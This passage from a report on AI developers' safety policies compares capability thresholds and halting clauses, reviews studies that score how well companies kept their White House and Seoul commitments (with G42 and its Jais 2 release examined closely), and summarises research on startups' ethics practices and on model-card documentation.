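The four ceilings average exactly 51%, the same as the overall ceiling, so the areas seem to count equally. If so, a company with the median governance score could gain about 14 points overall by copying its competitors' best governance commitments. That would raise a typical policy from 18% to about 32%, close to Anthropic's score, without any new tests or safeguards. Governance text is easy to copy because committees and reporting lines are similar across industries. A small developer that raised its score this way might have greatly improved its practices or only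 the wording of its policy.

Copying other companies' policies would help a startup least with risk analysis, where even the best practices from all of them combined score only 28%. All twelve companies score below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, and they tend to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most score near zero on committing to look for dangers nobody has listed yet. No competitor has published a good policy in these areas for a startup to copy.

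Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present but not how good it is, that their scoring involves subjective judgment, and that a documented commitment may not match practice. They conclude that the policies may be more useful for companies' own planning than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

### Three biological thresholds compared

Anthropic, G42 and Magic each describe a level of a model's biological capability that calls for stronger safeguards. The Anthropic text is the version in METR's comparison.

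| Developer | Whom the model helps | What they can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and deploy it |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | Develop a biological weapon |
| Magic | A non-expert | Synthesise a viable pandemic agent |

G42 and Magic each add a second route. G42's covers help with designing new biological weapons that could do much more damage, and Magic's covers an expert using the model to synthesise a new biological threat.

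Suppose tests show that a model gives science graduates significant help in making and using a known pathogen that does not spread from person to person, but does not help beginners. The model would cross Anthropic's threshold but probably not G42's, because G42's threshold refers to a person with only introductory experience and the pathogen is not new. Magic could argue either way. Its policy opens with a broad description that would cover the model: expert-level guidance that makes bioweapons more accessible or more severe. A narrower reading would exclude the model because the pathogen could not cause a pandemic, and that reading is easier to defend because Magic calls its levels illustrative.

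G42's clause is stricter in one respect, because it applies once a beginner can develop a weapon, whereas Anthropic's applies only if the person can also deploy it. If a model helped people make a nerve agent, only Anthropic's threshold would clearly apply, since the other two concern biology.

All of these companies could have written what they did in good faith. The three clauses would still get the same "yes" for capability thresholds, and a company that copied one would also copy its gaps.

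### What each company promises to halt

Halting conditions are the most demanding commitments in a safety policy, and their wording varies between developers. In the policies that METR compares, Magic, OpenAI and Meta each narrow the Seoul pledge not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds.

| Developer | What triggers the halt | What the company may still do |
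|---|---|---|
| Magic | A model passes the coding score before adequate danger tests exist | Resume once the tests exist, even before it knows how well its safeguards work |
| OpenAI | A model reaches the "High" level and its risks are not "sufficiently minimized" | Keep developing the model, with security controls, while it holds back the release |
| Meta | A model reaches the "critical" level and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Continue if the model does not "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |

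Magic's halt is the easiest to trigger, because it depends on a public benchmark, but also the easiest to end, because Magic decides which tests are adequate. The company promises to pause for an actual danger only as a worst-case response to a crossed red line.

OpenAI sets separate requirements for release and development. During development, it requires safeguards against severe harm only for models at its "Critical" level, whether or not it plans to release them. A model at the lower "High" level can stay in the laboratory without these safeguards. The company itself decides whether safeguards are sufficient, which is the hardest judgment. Under its current policy, an internal safety group reviews the evidence, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers point out that OpenAI's leadership can override the group.

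Because Meta's threshold uses the word "uniquely", a Meta model arguably doesn't meet it if another company has already released one that gives an attacker the same help, so Meta could proceed. A small developer that borrowed this wording might never reach the threshold, because a company that trails the leaders is rarely the first to build a model with a given ability. A further framework that Meta published in April 2026 also counts a model as critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe.

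Some of the best-known promises to halt development have since become weaker. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone while others continue. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Smaller companies that copied a firm halting clause before 2026 may now have a stricter written promise than the company they copied.

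### Grades for companies with and without a policy

Unlike the studies of policy texts, the Future of Life Institute's index includes companies that have published no safety policy, so readers can compare them with companies that have. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, up to 3 June, and sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them.

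| Company | Published policy | Grade for safety frameworks | Grade for current harms | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | B− | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | yes | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | yes | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | yes | C− | D− | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | no | D− | C− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | no | D− | C− | 0.87 |
| xAI | yes | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | no | F | D− | 0.47 |
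| Mistral | no | F | F | 0.33 |

The five companies with a policy average 1.78, compared with 0.64 for the four without one. Publishing a policy may contribute to the difference but cannot explain much of it. The companies at the top also run more tests, publish more research and disclose more about their models.

xAI did slightly better than Z.ai on safety frameworks and risk assessment, so Z.ai's higher rank does not show that a policy is worthless. Z.ai had the higher grade in only one area, current harms, where the reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to generate sexual images of children on a large scale. That failure is serious, but it has little to do with whether a policy on biological weapons or cyberattacks works. xAI had ranked fourth in the previous edition, six months earlier.

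Mistral came last, with an F in five of the six areas. It is the only European company in the index, so its result is weak evidence about European developers in general, but it does suggest that failure to publish is not limited to Chinese developers.

The index's grades for frameworks are not fully independent of the SaferAI scores, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence in that area, though its own panel assigns the grades. If a policy is marked down for the same gap in both, the two criticisms may come from the same reading of the text.

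### How Chinese regulation affects the grades

According to the index, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have no published frameworks, and their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation "rather than independent safety leadership". The institute gave its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules in each area to avoid marking companies down for relying on law where Western ones rely on voluntary documents. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), names some of the rules that helped, such as binding requirements to label AI-generated content and report incidents.

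Crediting companies for their legal duties is a reasonable way to compare them across legal systems, since a legal duty may constrain a company more than a promise it can rewrite. But it also credits Z.ai for things that every competitor under the same law has to do. DeepSeek works under the same national rules and scored only about half as much as Z.ai, so something else must explain the gap. Z.ai answered the survey, and the reviewers gave it some credit for having a dedicated safety team.

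Chinese rules also address different dangers than frontier safety policies do. A 2025 national standard for generative AI services lists 31 categories of risk, including discrimination, unfair commercial conduct and unlawful content. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly address content and security problems rather than catastrophes, and they recommend that regulators make frontier safety policies compulsory. Official guidance has gone further than binding law. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, issued in September 2026 by TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, warns that AI is beginning to speed up its own improvement and raises the question of whether people will be able to predict and control the result.

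In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, although no policy required it to. It planned to test and strengthen the model's safeguards during that time, and to give access only to selected security partners. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

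Z.ai had reason to be cautious with GLM-5.3. The model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, had refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Because Z.ai had published no capability threshold, outsiders could not tell which test result would have made it wait longer than two weeks.

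## Whether developers did what they had promised

Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 as a precaution, though it had never promised to do so. Companies with a published policy can be judged by whether they took the precautions they promised. The most systematic evidence on whether developers kept their word concerns an older set of pledges, which 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024.

### The White House commitments

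The companies made eight voluntary commitments. They promised to red-team their models (attack them to find weaknesses), share information about risks, secure their model weights, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish information about their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. The White House created no way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments.

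Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They used only evidence the companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024, including technical reports, blog posts and safety policies, and ignored leaks, news reports and other people's analyses. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%. The whole team discussed the rest.

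The average score was 53.3% (54% in the paper's abstract). OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with four. All 16 companies published information about what their models can do, which also serves as advertising, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

The companies did worst on securing model weights, by either set of figures in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The abstract gives an average of 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero, but the tables in the full version give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 22.9% and leaves ten companies on zero.

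The developers did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92.2%, but half of them received full marks despite making no models that produce either. Cohere, whose main model handled text, got four of its 13 points this way. Without those four indicators, its score would fall from 43% to 35%.

### Early signatories, large companies and forum members

Companies that signed earlier scored higher.

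| Signing round | Companies | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% | 36.7% to 83.3% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% | 36.7% to 53.3% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% | – |

Apple had only five months before the cut-off, which may partly explain its score. Extra time doesn't explain the gap between the first two groups well, because both had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Electric utilities that joined Climate Challenge early also did better than those that joined late.

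But signing early overlaps almost completely with belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry association. Its six members at the end of 2024 all signed in the first round, and they averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Inflection, the only company that signed in July 2023 and was not a member, scored 36.7%, below the average for companies that signed in September. This suggests that signing early did little by itself, but Inflection is only one company, and an unusual one, since Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024.

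Membership raises a company's score directly, because one indicator is whether the company belongs to a forum whose members share information about risks. But that indicator is worth only 3.3 points, and the gap between members and non-members is 34 points. The Forum has also published technical reports on carrying out commitments like these, which may have helped its members. Companies that already took the work seriously may also have been more likely to join.

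Company size explains much less. Apple and Nvidia are far larger than Anthropic but scored 13.3% and 50%, compared with Anthropic's 80%. The effect of size is easier to isolate in the September group because none of its companies belonged to the Forum. Its five established companies (Adobe, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir and Salesforce) averaged 47%, and its three startups (Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI) averaged 40%. With only eight companies, a seven-point gap could easily be due to chance.

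A company's line of business probably matters more than its size. All 16 companies signed essentially the same text, even though a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for a company that hardly develops models. The Forum's members build large general-purpose models, so more of the commitments applied to them.

The commitments also had a narrow scope, but the study did not excuse any company on that basis. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. A small company that signed in July and never caught up with GPT-4 could argue that the commitments had never applied to its models. Signatories to the Seoul commitments whose models trail the leaders can make the same argument.

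### What the White House scores measure

A zero in the study means that the researchers found no document showing that the company had done what it promised, though it may still have done so. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company that guards its model weights well has good reason to keep the details secret. The low scores for securing weights are therefore the hardest to interpret. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites the study and says companies showed "the lowest commitment" in this area, a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

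Scores can also be too generous, because a company could earn a point by describing a procedure that its staff ignore. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting the sexual exploitation of children there. The researchers knew this but had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company also did something that contradicted them.

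Several companies published accounts of how they had kept the commitments, and Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with them. Meta counted the public documentation of its models as sharing information with governments and other companies. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for reporting security flaws as evidence, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. The researchers rejected both claims. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company had fulfilled them, which would prevent most disputes of this kind.

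None of the 16 companies is based in Asia or the Gulf, and Cohere is the only small developer among them that has published a frontier safety policy. Assessing other small or non-Western developers means comparing each company's promises with what it did next. This is often difficult because, as Stelling and colleagues observe, it is hard to tell whether a company has kept a vague commitment. G42 is the best case to start with because it attached dates to its promises.

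### G42's promises and its October 2025 report

G42 published its safety policy on 5 February 2025, with a three-phase plan. In the first six months, it would set up governance structures, basic security and definitions of dangerous capabilities. In the next six, it would expand its safeguards, red-teaming and monitoring. After that, it would keep improving them and work more with outsiders. In its launch announcement, G42 also promised yearly external reviews and a transparency report with "key safety insights and risk assessments". Cabral (2025), in *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern*, wrote that the policy could become a model for others in the region.

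G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) appeared on 7 October, eight months after the policy. The table compares the promises with the public evidence, on the assumption that the first yearly review and report were due within a year of the policy.

| Promise | Due | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report | February 2026 | Published in October 2025 |
| Include safety insights and risk assessments | February 2026 | Describes how G42 assesses risk, without an assessment of any named model |
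| Set up governance structures | August 2025 | Committees have written duties, but the top council was apparently not yet active in October |
| Expand red-teaming and monitoring | February 2026 | G42 requires red-teaming, but gives no results |
| Have an external review every year | February 2026 | Still a plan in October 2025, with no published review on record |
| Evaluate models for dangerous capabilities | Throughout each model's life | No results for biological or cyberattack capability |

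G42 clearly kept its promise to publish a report, and did so early. The report covers far more than severe risks. G42 describes an executive council, two review committees, a central responsible AI team and a network of "ambassadors" in its business units. It has a checklist of more than forty questions for AI bought from other companies, and an anonymous hotline run by a third party. It also lists 23 initiatives, including external auditing. G42 writes that many are under way and the rest are scheduled, but the list does not show which have started.

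G42 reports that 92% of its full-time employees have completed basic training on AI risks and ethics, and that a data-labelling programme improved the accuracy of Arabic speech recognition by 13%. It gives no scores from dangerous-capability tests in the report and does not say whether any model came near a threshold. One of the committees can halt a project that poses unacceptable risks, but G42 gives no example of a project it stopped or changed.

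The top council is the clearest sign of delay. Two months after the deadline for governance structures, G42 wrote that the council's terms of reference were in place and that it was "ready to actively engage", which suggests that it had not yet started work. However, the February policy had assigned oversight of frontier models to a different body, a governance board with four named executives. By October, a committee with a similar name had the same duties. G42 described these at length but did not name the committee's members or mention any decision they had made.

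G42 wrote that it "will conduct annual external governance audits" and referred readers to later pages for details. There it expressed support for auditing but named no auditor and gave no date. G42 could have been audited in the next four months without publishing the audit, because it had not promised to release its audits.

The October text repeats, word for word, a 24-word sentence from the February announcement that introduces the policy's "multi-layered approach". Reusing a good description is harmless, but it doesn't show readers what changed in those eight months. The list of dangers did change slightly. In its online summary of the policy, G42 named autonomous operation as a possible future addition to its thresholds, but in October it wrote as if the policy already had a threshold for autonomous decision-making. Either G42 had added one, or the October description was imprecise.

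A second report would help settle several of these questions. G42 promised to update the report every year, so the next was due around October 2026, but none is on record. In February 2026, the newest item on G42's *Publications* page was the October 2025 report. An announcement that month mentioned that G42 had issued a "Responsible AI Compendium", which was not among the page's four documents.

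The evidence shows that G42 had written down who should make decisions about dangerous models but had not yet made any such decision public. This does not prove that G42 ignores its policy, because eight months is a short time to build committees across a large group of companies.

### The release of Jais 2

G42 had an opportunity to show that it was keeping its promises on 9 December 2025, when its subsidiary Inception released Jais 2, an Arabic and English language model, with the chip company Cerebras and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Anyone can download its weights.

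G42's policy has four levels of security for model weights. Only the first, for models with no significant security risks, allows open release. Higher levels require controls on who can access the weights, which are impossible once the weights are public. If the policy applied to Jais 2, someone must have decided that the model belonged at level 1, and a reader would hope to find that decision in the model's documentation.

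G42 has thresholds for models that could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, but the evaluations in the technical report, *Jais 2* (2025) by the Jais Team, do not test for either danger. The report's long chapter on safety covers other risks. The team trained the model on 136,393 examples explaining why Arabic sentences are or are not offensive, and on about 116,000 questions and answers about sensitive subjects. They then tested it with around 5,800 Arabic prompts on subjects such as misinformation, discrimination, malicious uses and regional politics.

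An automated judge rated 82.8% of the larger model's answers to general questions as safe. The figure rose to 88% with a safety prompt, a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests. The lower number is more relevant to an open release, since anyone who downloads the weights can leave the prompt out. The team also changed one of the benchmark's scoring questions after finding that it marked many harmless answers as unsafe. The change may well have been a correction, but the developers made it themselves. Part of what the test counts as safety is also political, since one scoring question is whether an answer affirms a country's sovereign rights and historical claims.

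These tests count in G42's favour in one respect, because its policy raises the possibility of testing Arabic models in Arabic and the Jais team did so thoroughly for everyday harms.

Jais 2 was probably not dangerous enough to need more. The team trained it on about 2.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took roughly 9 × 10²³ operations, which is 9% of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and 1% of California's. An evaluation for biological or cyber risk would most likely have found little. Still, a short note giving G42's classification of the model and the reason for it would have taken almost no effort, and would have shown that the policy played a part in the release. MBZUAI (2025) instead announced that Jais 2 had "a comprehensive safety-first framework", by which it meant training, evaluation and user feedback.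 G42 might also argue that its policy does not cover models it builds with partners, but that would exclude much of its most visible work.

### Magic, Naver and Cohere

The other three small or non-Western developers with a policy are harder to follow, because their promises produce less that outsiders can see.

Magic's main promise takes effect only if a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench. The model that Magic described in September 2026 may well have done so. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to that score in 2024, so a model that predicts text better than every open base model would probably exceed it once Magic had trained it to follow instructions. A raw base model could score lower. If Magic has crossed the threshold, it should have an updated policy.

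Naver's rule of evaluating every three months was in force from 2024 until July 2026, so a complete record would contain at least six evaluations, but outsiders have no such record to check. The Seoul commitments, as AGORA reproduces them, allow companies to change their approach over time but require them to publish the changes and their reasons. Naver was therefore allowed to drop the rule, provided that it explained why.

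Cohere's policy gives outsiders the least to check. It lacks the thresholds, evaluation schedule and halting conditions that METR looks for, so no model release could clearly break it. The best evidence about Cohere's conduct comes from third parties. In the White House study, Cohere earned the point for using outside red-teamers but none for internal red-teaming, publishing safety evaluations or securing model weights. Its safety policy does commit it to securing weights, but Cohere published the policy after the study's cut-off, so the zero is not evidence that it broke that commitment.

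The Jais team, a competitor of Cohere, also ran its Arabic safety tests on a small Arabic model from Cohere. Cohere had dated the model February 2025, the month in which most companies published their policies. It averaged 89.4% over five measures, slightly better than the 87.9% of the smaller version of Jais 2. The tests are relevant to Cohere's policy because discriminatory output is one of the risks it covers. The result shows that the model behaved reasonably well in Arabic, but not that Cohere used its policy to achieve this.

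All of these companies also promised to update their policies. In December 2025, METR's list of policies had a "last updated" entry for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none for Magic, Naver, G42 or Cohere. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had none either, so company size doesn't explain the difference. Most of the policies without an update were less than a year old. Magic's and Naver's were older, so the lack of a listed update through 2025, when models improved quickly, is more noticeable.

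### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, tried to grade the sixteen original Seoul signatories soon after the Paris deadline. It announced in a press release on 19 February 2025 that most of them, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every component of their promise (The Midas Project, 2025).

This test is strict, since a company fails if it misses any one component. It also groups together companies that failed for very different reasons. Mistral published no policy, while Meta and xAI both published policies in early 2025 but failed because of what those policies contained.

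The grades mainly reflect the quality of the commitments as written, but they also take account of implementation where there was evidence of it. They were given days after a deadline for publishing policies, so there could have been little such evidence for companies that had only just published theirs. The tracker is therefore closer to the studies that score policy wording than to the White House study. Its author asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and described them as one opinionated view.

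That caution is easily left out when others cite the grades. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, refers to the tracker as a civil society assessment of the commitments. The tracker is still useful for the narrower purpose of establishing whether a company published a policy by a certain date, which readers can check without trusting the grader's opinions.

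### Weaker pledges at the large laboratories

Promises have proved fragile at large laboratories as well as small companies, since the large laboratories retreated from their pledges to pause. The White House scores predate that retreat because they rest on evidence collected only through the end of 2024. The same companies could score well on those commitments and later retreat from a promise that was harder to keep.

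A company can rewrite a promise without formally breaking the Seoul commitments if it publishes its reasons, as Anthropic did. But a promise that can be rewritten this way restricts a company much less than one it has to keep, especially if the company rewrites it just as keeping it becomes difficult.

This makes the leading laboratories an unreliable standard for judging small developers. If a startup changes nothing while Anthropic loosens its policy, the startup looks better by comparison, although its models are no safer. The leaders' rankings also change quickly, as when Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's index in the six months before July 2026.

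A company's own dated promises are a steadier measure. G42 had promised an external review by about February 2026, and that deadline did not depend on what Anthropic did that month. The leading companies' actions may still affect whether smaller ones keep their promises. Inspections of other American factories probably reassured factory owners that their competitors were also paying to comply. A startup that sees the best-known laboratories drop their most expensive promises has reason to think it would bear such costs alone.

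## What startups do in practice

Most AI startups have published no frontier safety policy, so outsiders cannot check their conduct against dated promises, as they can with G42. Researchers have instead asked startups about "ethical AI principles", which mostly deal with biased results and personal data, not biological weapons or cyberattacks. These principles are still a useful comparison, because a startup can write them easily but then has to decide whether to follow them when doing so would lose a customer.

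The evidence is thin, particularly outside the West. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work in companies. Only nine included participants from Asia. Interviews were the main method in 106 studies. Three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work, and two used controlled experiments. Most of what researchers know about practice therefore comes from people describing their own work.

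### A survey of 225 startups

In *Ethical AI development* (2022), Bessen, Impink and Seamans asked startups whether they had ever given anything up because of their principles. Between January and March 2021 they contacted 3,790 AI startups around the world, and 225 answered. Their main figures cover 160 of these, which had 36 employees on average. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

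| Answer | Startups | Share of all 160 | Share of the 93 with principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has ethical AI principles | 93 | 58% | 100% |
| Turned down business because of them | 37 | 23% | 40% |
| Stopped using some training data | 33 | 21% | 35% |
| Dismissed an employee | 10 | 6% | 11% |

More than half of the startups with principles had taken at least one of these three steps. The other startups' principles were not necessarily just for show, since a company that makes invoice-reading software, for example, may never have had a customer it ought to refuse.

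Startups that shared data with a large technology company were about 23 percentage points more likely to have principles, after allowing for size and location. They were also more likely to have turned down business or dropped data. Experience with the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, was similarly associated with having principles, but earlier funding was not. This fits the idea that companies adopt policies to satisfy organisations they depend on, though Bessen and colleagues could not rule out that large companies prefer partners that already have principles. *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), the published version, adds that startups with principles were more likely to seek expert advice and look for more diverse training data.

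### Who answered the survey

Only 6% of the startups replied. The true share with principles would be about 3% if none of the others had them, and about 98% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but founders who care about ethics were probably more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it, so the survey's 58% is more likely too high than too low. Bessen and colleagues adjusted for the age and location of the companies that replied, but that cannot correct for the founders' interest in ethics.

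Nobody checked the answers either. A founder might say the company dropped a dataset on principle when the data was also poor. Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that companies might have taken some of these steps anyway.

The regional figures are even less reliable because the sample included only 16 companies from Asia and eight from the Middle East and Africa. Asian startups were the most likely to have principles, at 71%, compared with 61% in North America, 58% in Europe, and 50% in the Middle East and Africa. But with 16 companies, a result of 71% is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 47% to 87%, even if the companies were a random sample. Bessen and colleagues also report 75% for startups with more than 50 employees and 60% for smaller ones. These figures cannot average to the overall 58%, so they must come from a different subset of the answers.

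*The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024), a set of slides from May 2024, reports almost the same figure from a larger round, which drew 376 responses from 4,593 startups. Of the respondents, 59% had principles. The sample focused on developed markets, mainly in Europe and the United States, and excluded China. Taking practical steps was associated with more funding later, but having a policy was not. *Start-ups and AI ethics*, an account of the resulting study by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that the association was significant for startups that took three or more steps and weak for those that took only one. The researchers thought investors had little reason to value a policy alone, because a startup could "copy stock language" from another company's policy.

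Some of those practical steps are poor measures of ethics. The most common was hiring a woman or a member of a minority as a programmer, which 62% of the startups had done. Many companies would do that simply because they needed a programmer. According to Gilbert + Tobin, almost 80% of the startups had taken at least one step, which probably overstates how many had made a deliberate effort.

More recent surveys do not fill the gap. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in AI development roles in 43 countries, a much wider spread than the startup surveys. But because it surveyed individuals, its results cannot show what share of startups have a policy or have lost anything by following one. No survey on record from 2025 or 2026 covers those questions for startups in Asia or the Gulf.

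The few studies of Asian practitioners are mostly about attitudes. Deng and colleagues describe several in which technically trained staff were enthusiastic about progress and played down responsible AI, often because their companies put innovation first. One of these studies compared Chinese and American practitioners in 2023 and found the Chinese group more optimistic about big data, which that group saw as a way to reduce income gaps between regions. The studies provide little evidence on whether Chinese startups test their models for dangerous abilities.

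### Obstacles inside large companies

Interviews give a better idea of why companies fail to follow their own policies, which researchers call decoupling. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. The researchers approached more than 150 people, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the study may be missing the people with the worst stories.

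Engineers and product managers usually told the ethics workers they were happy to help, and few of the workers met open hostility. But the companies were organised around launching products and tended not to act on recommendations that might delay a launch. Managers also rewarded measurable results, and prevented harm is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on. Those who kept objecting took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

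*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), based on interviews with 26 professionals in the United States, found that ethics staff similarly lacked authority. They had set up standard documents, review steps and reusable tools, but product teams still decided whether to change the product. Ethics staff were much more likely to succeed when they could cite a regulation or describe an ethical problem as a product defect.

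Employees at small developers can rarely cite customer complaints or a legal duty to justify expensive tests for severe risks, such as biological ones. Customers are unlikely to complain that a coding model knows too much about biology, and most small developers fall below the computing and revenue thresholds in the new safety laws.

Product managers coordinate the engineers, designers and others working on a product. Those interviewed for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) generally saw themselves as maintaining standards that their superiors had set, although their role might seem to give them the authority that ethics staff lack. Some at larger companies assumed that another team had already checked whether an AI tool was safe to use. The paper draws on interviews with 25 product managers in the United States and a survey of 303 people in product roles,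 mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. In the survey, 77% said that a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" means was a problem for them or their team.

| What respondents said they had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Considered and protected data privacy | 46.9% |
| Taken training in responsible AI | 42.6% |
| Asked about a model's data or limitations | 38.3% |
| Tested for fairness or bias | 30.0% |
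| Audited generative AI tools | 25.4% |
| Red-teamed a model | 14.2% |
| None of the listed actions | 19.8% |

Red-teaming was the least common practice, although it is the closest of those listed to what frontier developers promise in their safety policies. It requires time, skills and usually a superior's approval, whereas one manager can read a supplier's privacy terms in an afternoon without asking anyone.

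Company policy had its strongest association with red-teaming. Smith and colleagues report an odds ratio of 14.44, and describe red-teaming as 14 times more likely where a company had a policy on generative AI. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so an odds ratio usually exaggerates the difference in probability. If 5% of respondents without a policy had red-teamed a model, their odds would be 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 0.76 for respondents with a policy, which is a probability of 43%. Red-teaming would then be about nine times as common with a policy.

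The policy may not have caused the difference. A company that already wanted to red-team its models might write a policy to organise the work. The same person also reported both the policy and the practice. Many respondents worked in manufacturing or retail and probably used AI tools without training any models. Google funded the research, and a large technology company in California circulated the call for interviewees.

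### Startups with no safety staff

Deng and colleagues cite six studies in which startups found it harder than large companies did to support responsible AI work. People in small firms often understood why they should check a model for bias, but they were trying to release a product before the money ran out.

Other obstacles would probably disappear in a company of twenty people. The founder who signs the safety policy may also decide when to release the model, so nobody has to persuade a distant product team. The disadvantage is that nobody is assigned to raise safety questions. A manager at a large company may wrongly believe that another team has run a safety test, but a startup may have no other team, and everyone may know that the test has not been run.

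A safety department is not always necessary. Smith and colleagues cite a 2022 study of German startups in which ethical practices worked because staff treated them as both a personal and a shared responsibility. Those companies drew on a German tradition of group decision-making, so a startup elsewhere might not get the same result by copying their documents.

Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American startups for *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*. Many took care over their data and tests but felt that investors wanted a simpler, more exciting story, so their public claims were less rigorous than their work, which is the reverse of safetywashing.

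One startup described how to satisfy outsiders who expected at least 90% accuracy. If a model fell short when the correct answer had to be among its top three guesses, the company could count the top five instead. Another startup had included more varied data so that its model would work for more people, and then looked worse than competitors that had tested on easier data. A startup could likewise change how it counts a benchmark score until its model falls below a capability threshold.

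Most of the entrepreneurs supported privacy rules, and some protected users' data before any law required it, because they agreed with the aim. They were much more critical of the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process for medical AI, which they found slow and expensive. Some looked for loopholes, and one company moved away from products that its founder thought could save lives. A startup that borrows a safety policy may likewise keep the promises it believes in without supervision but avoid expensive tests whose purpose it doubts.

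### Which parts of a template developers fill in

Model cards provide evidence that does not depend on anyone's account of their own work. These documents accompany models and describe how the developer trained them, what they are for and where they fail. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, offers a standard structure for them. Many of the people who upload models there are hobbyists or academics, so the cards show how people in general, rather than startups in particular, treat a safety template.

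*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 32,111 cards on the site in October 2022, using keyword searches to see which sections each card contained.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

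Developers mostly filled in what they already knew from building the model and left out what would have required further tests or admitting weaknesses. Popular models had better model cards, but even among the top 100, most had no section on limitations. A completed section can also mean little. Of the 639 cards with an environmental section, 542 contained text identical to the template of automated training software, which had apparently inserted it.

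A keyword search can also count a heading with nothing useful under it. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examines the text of the sections on risks, limitations, bias and misuse, using the 2022 data and a much larger set from July 2024.

| | October 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models on the site | 74,970 | 765,973 |
| Models with a card | 32,111 | 461,181 |
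| Cards with a section on risks | 5,546 | 64,116 |
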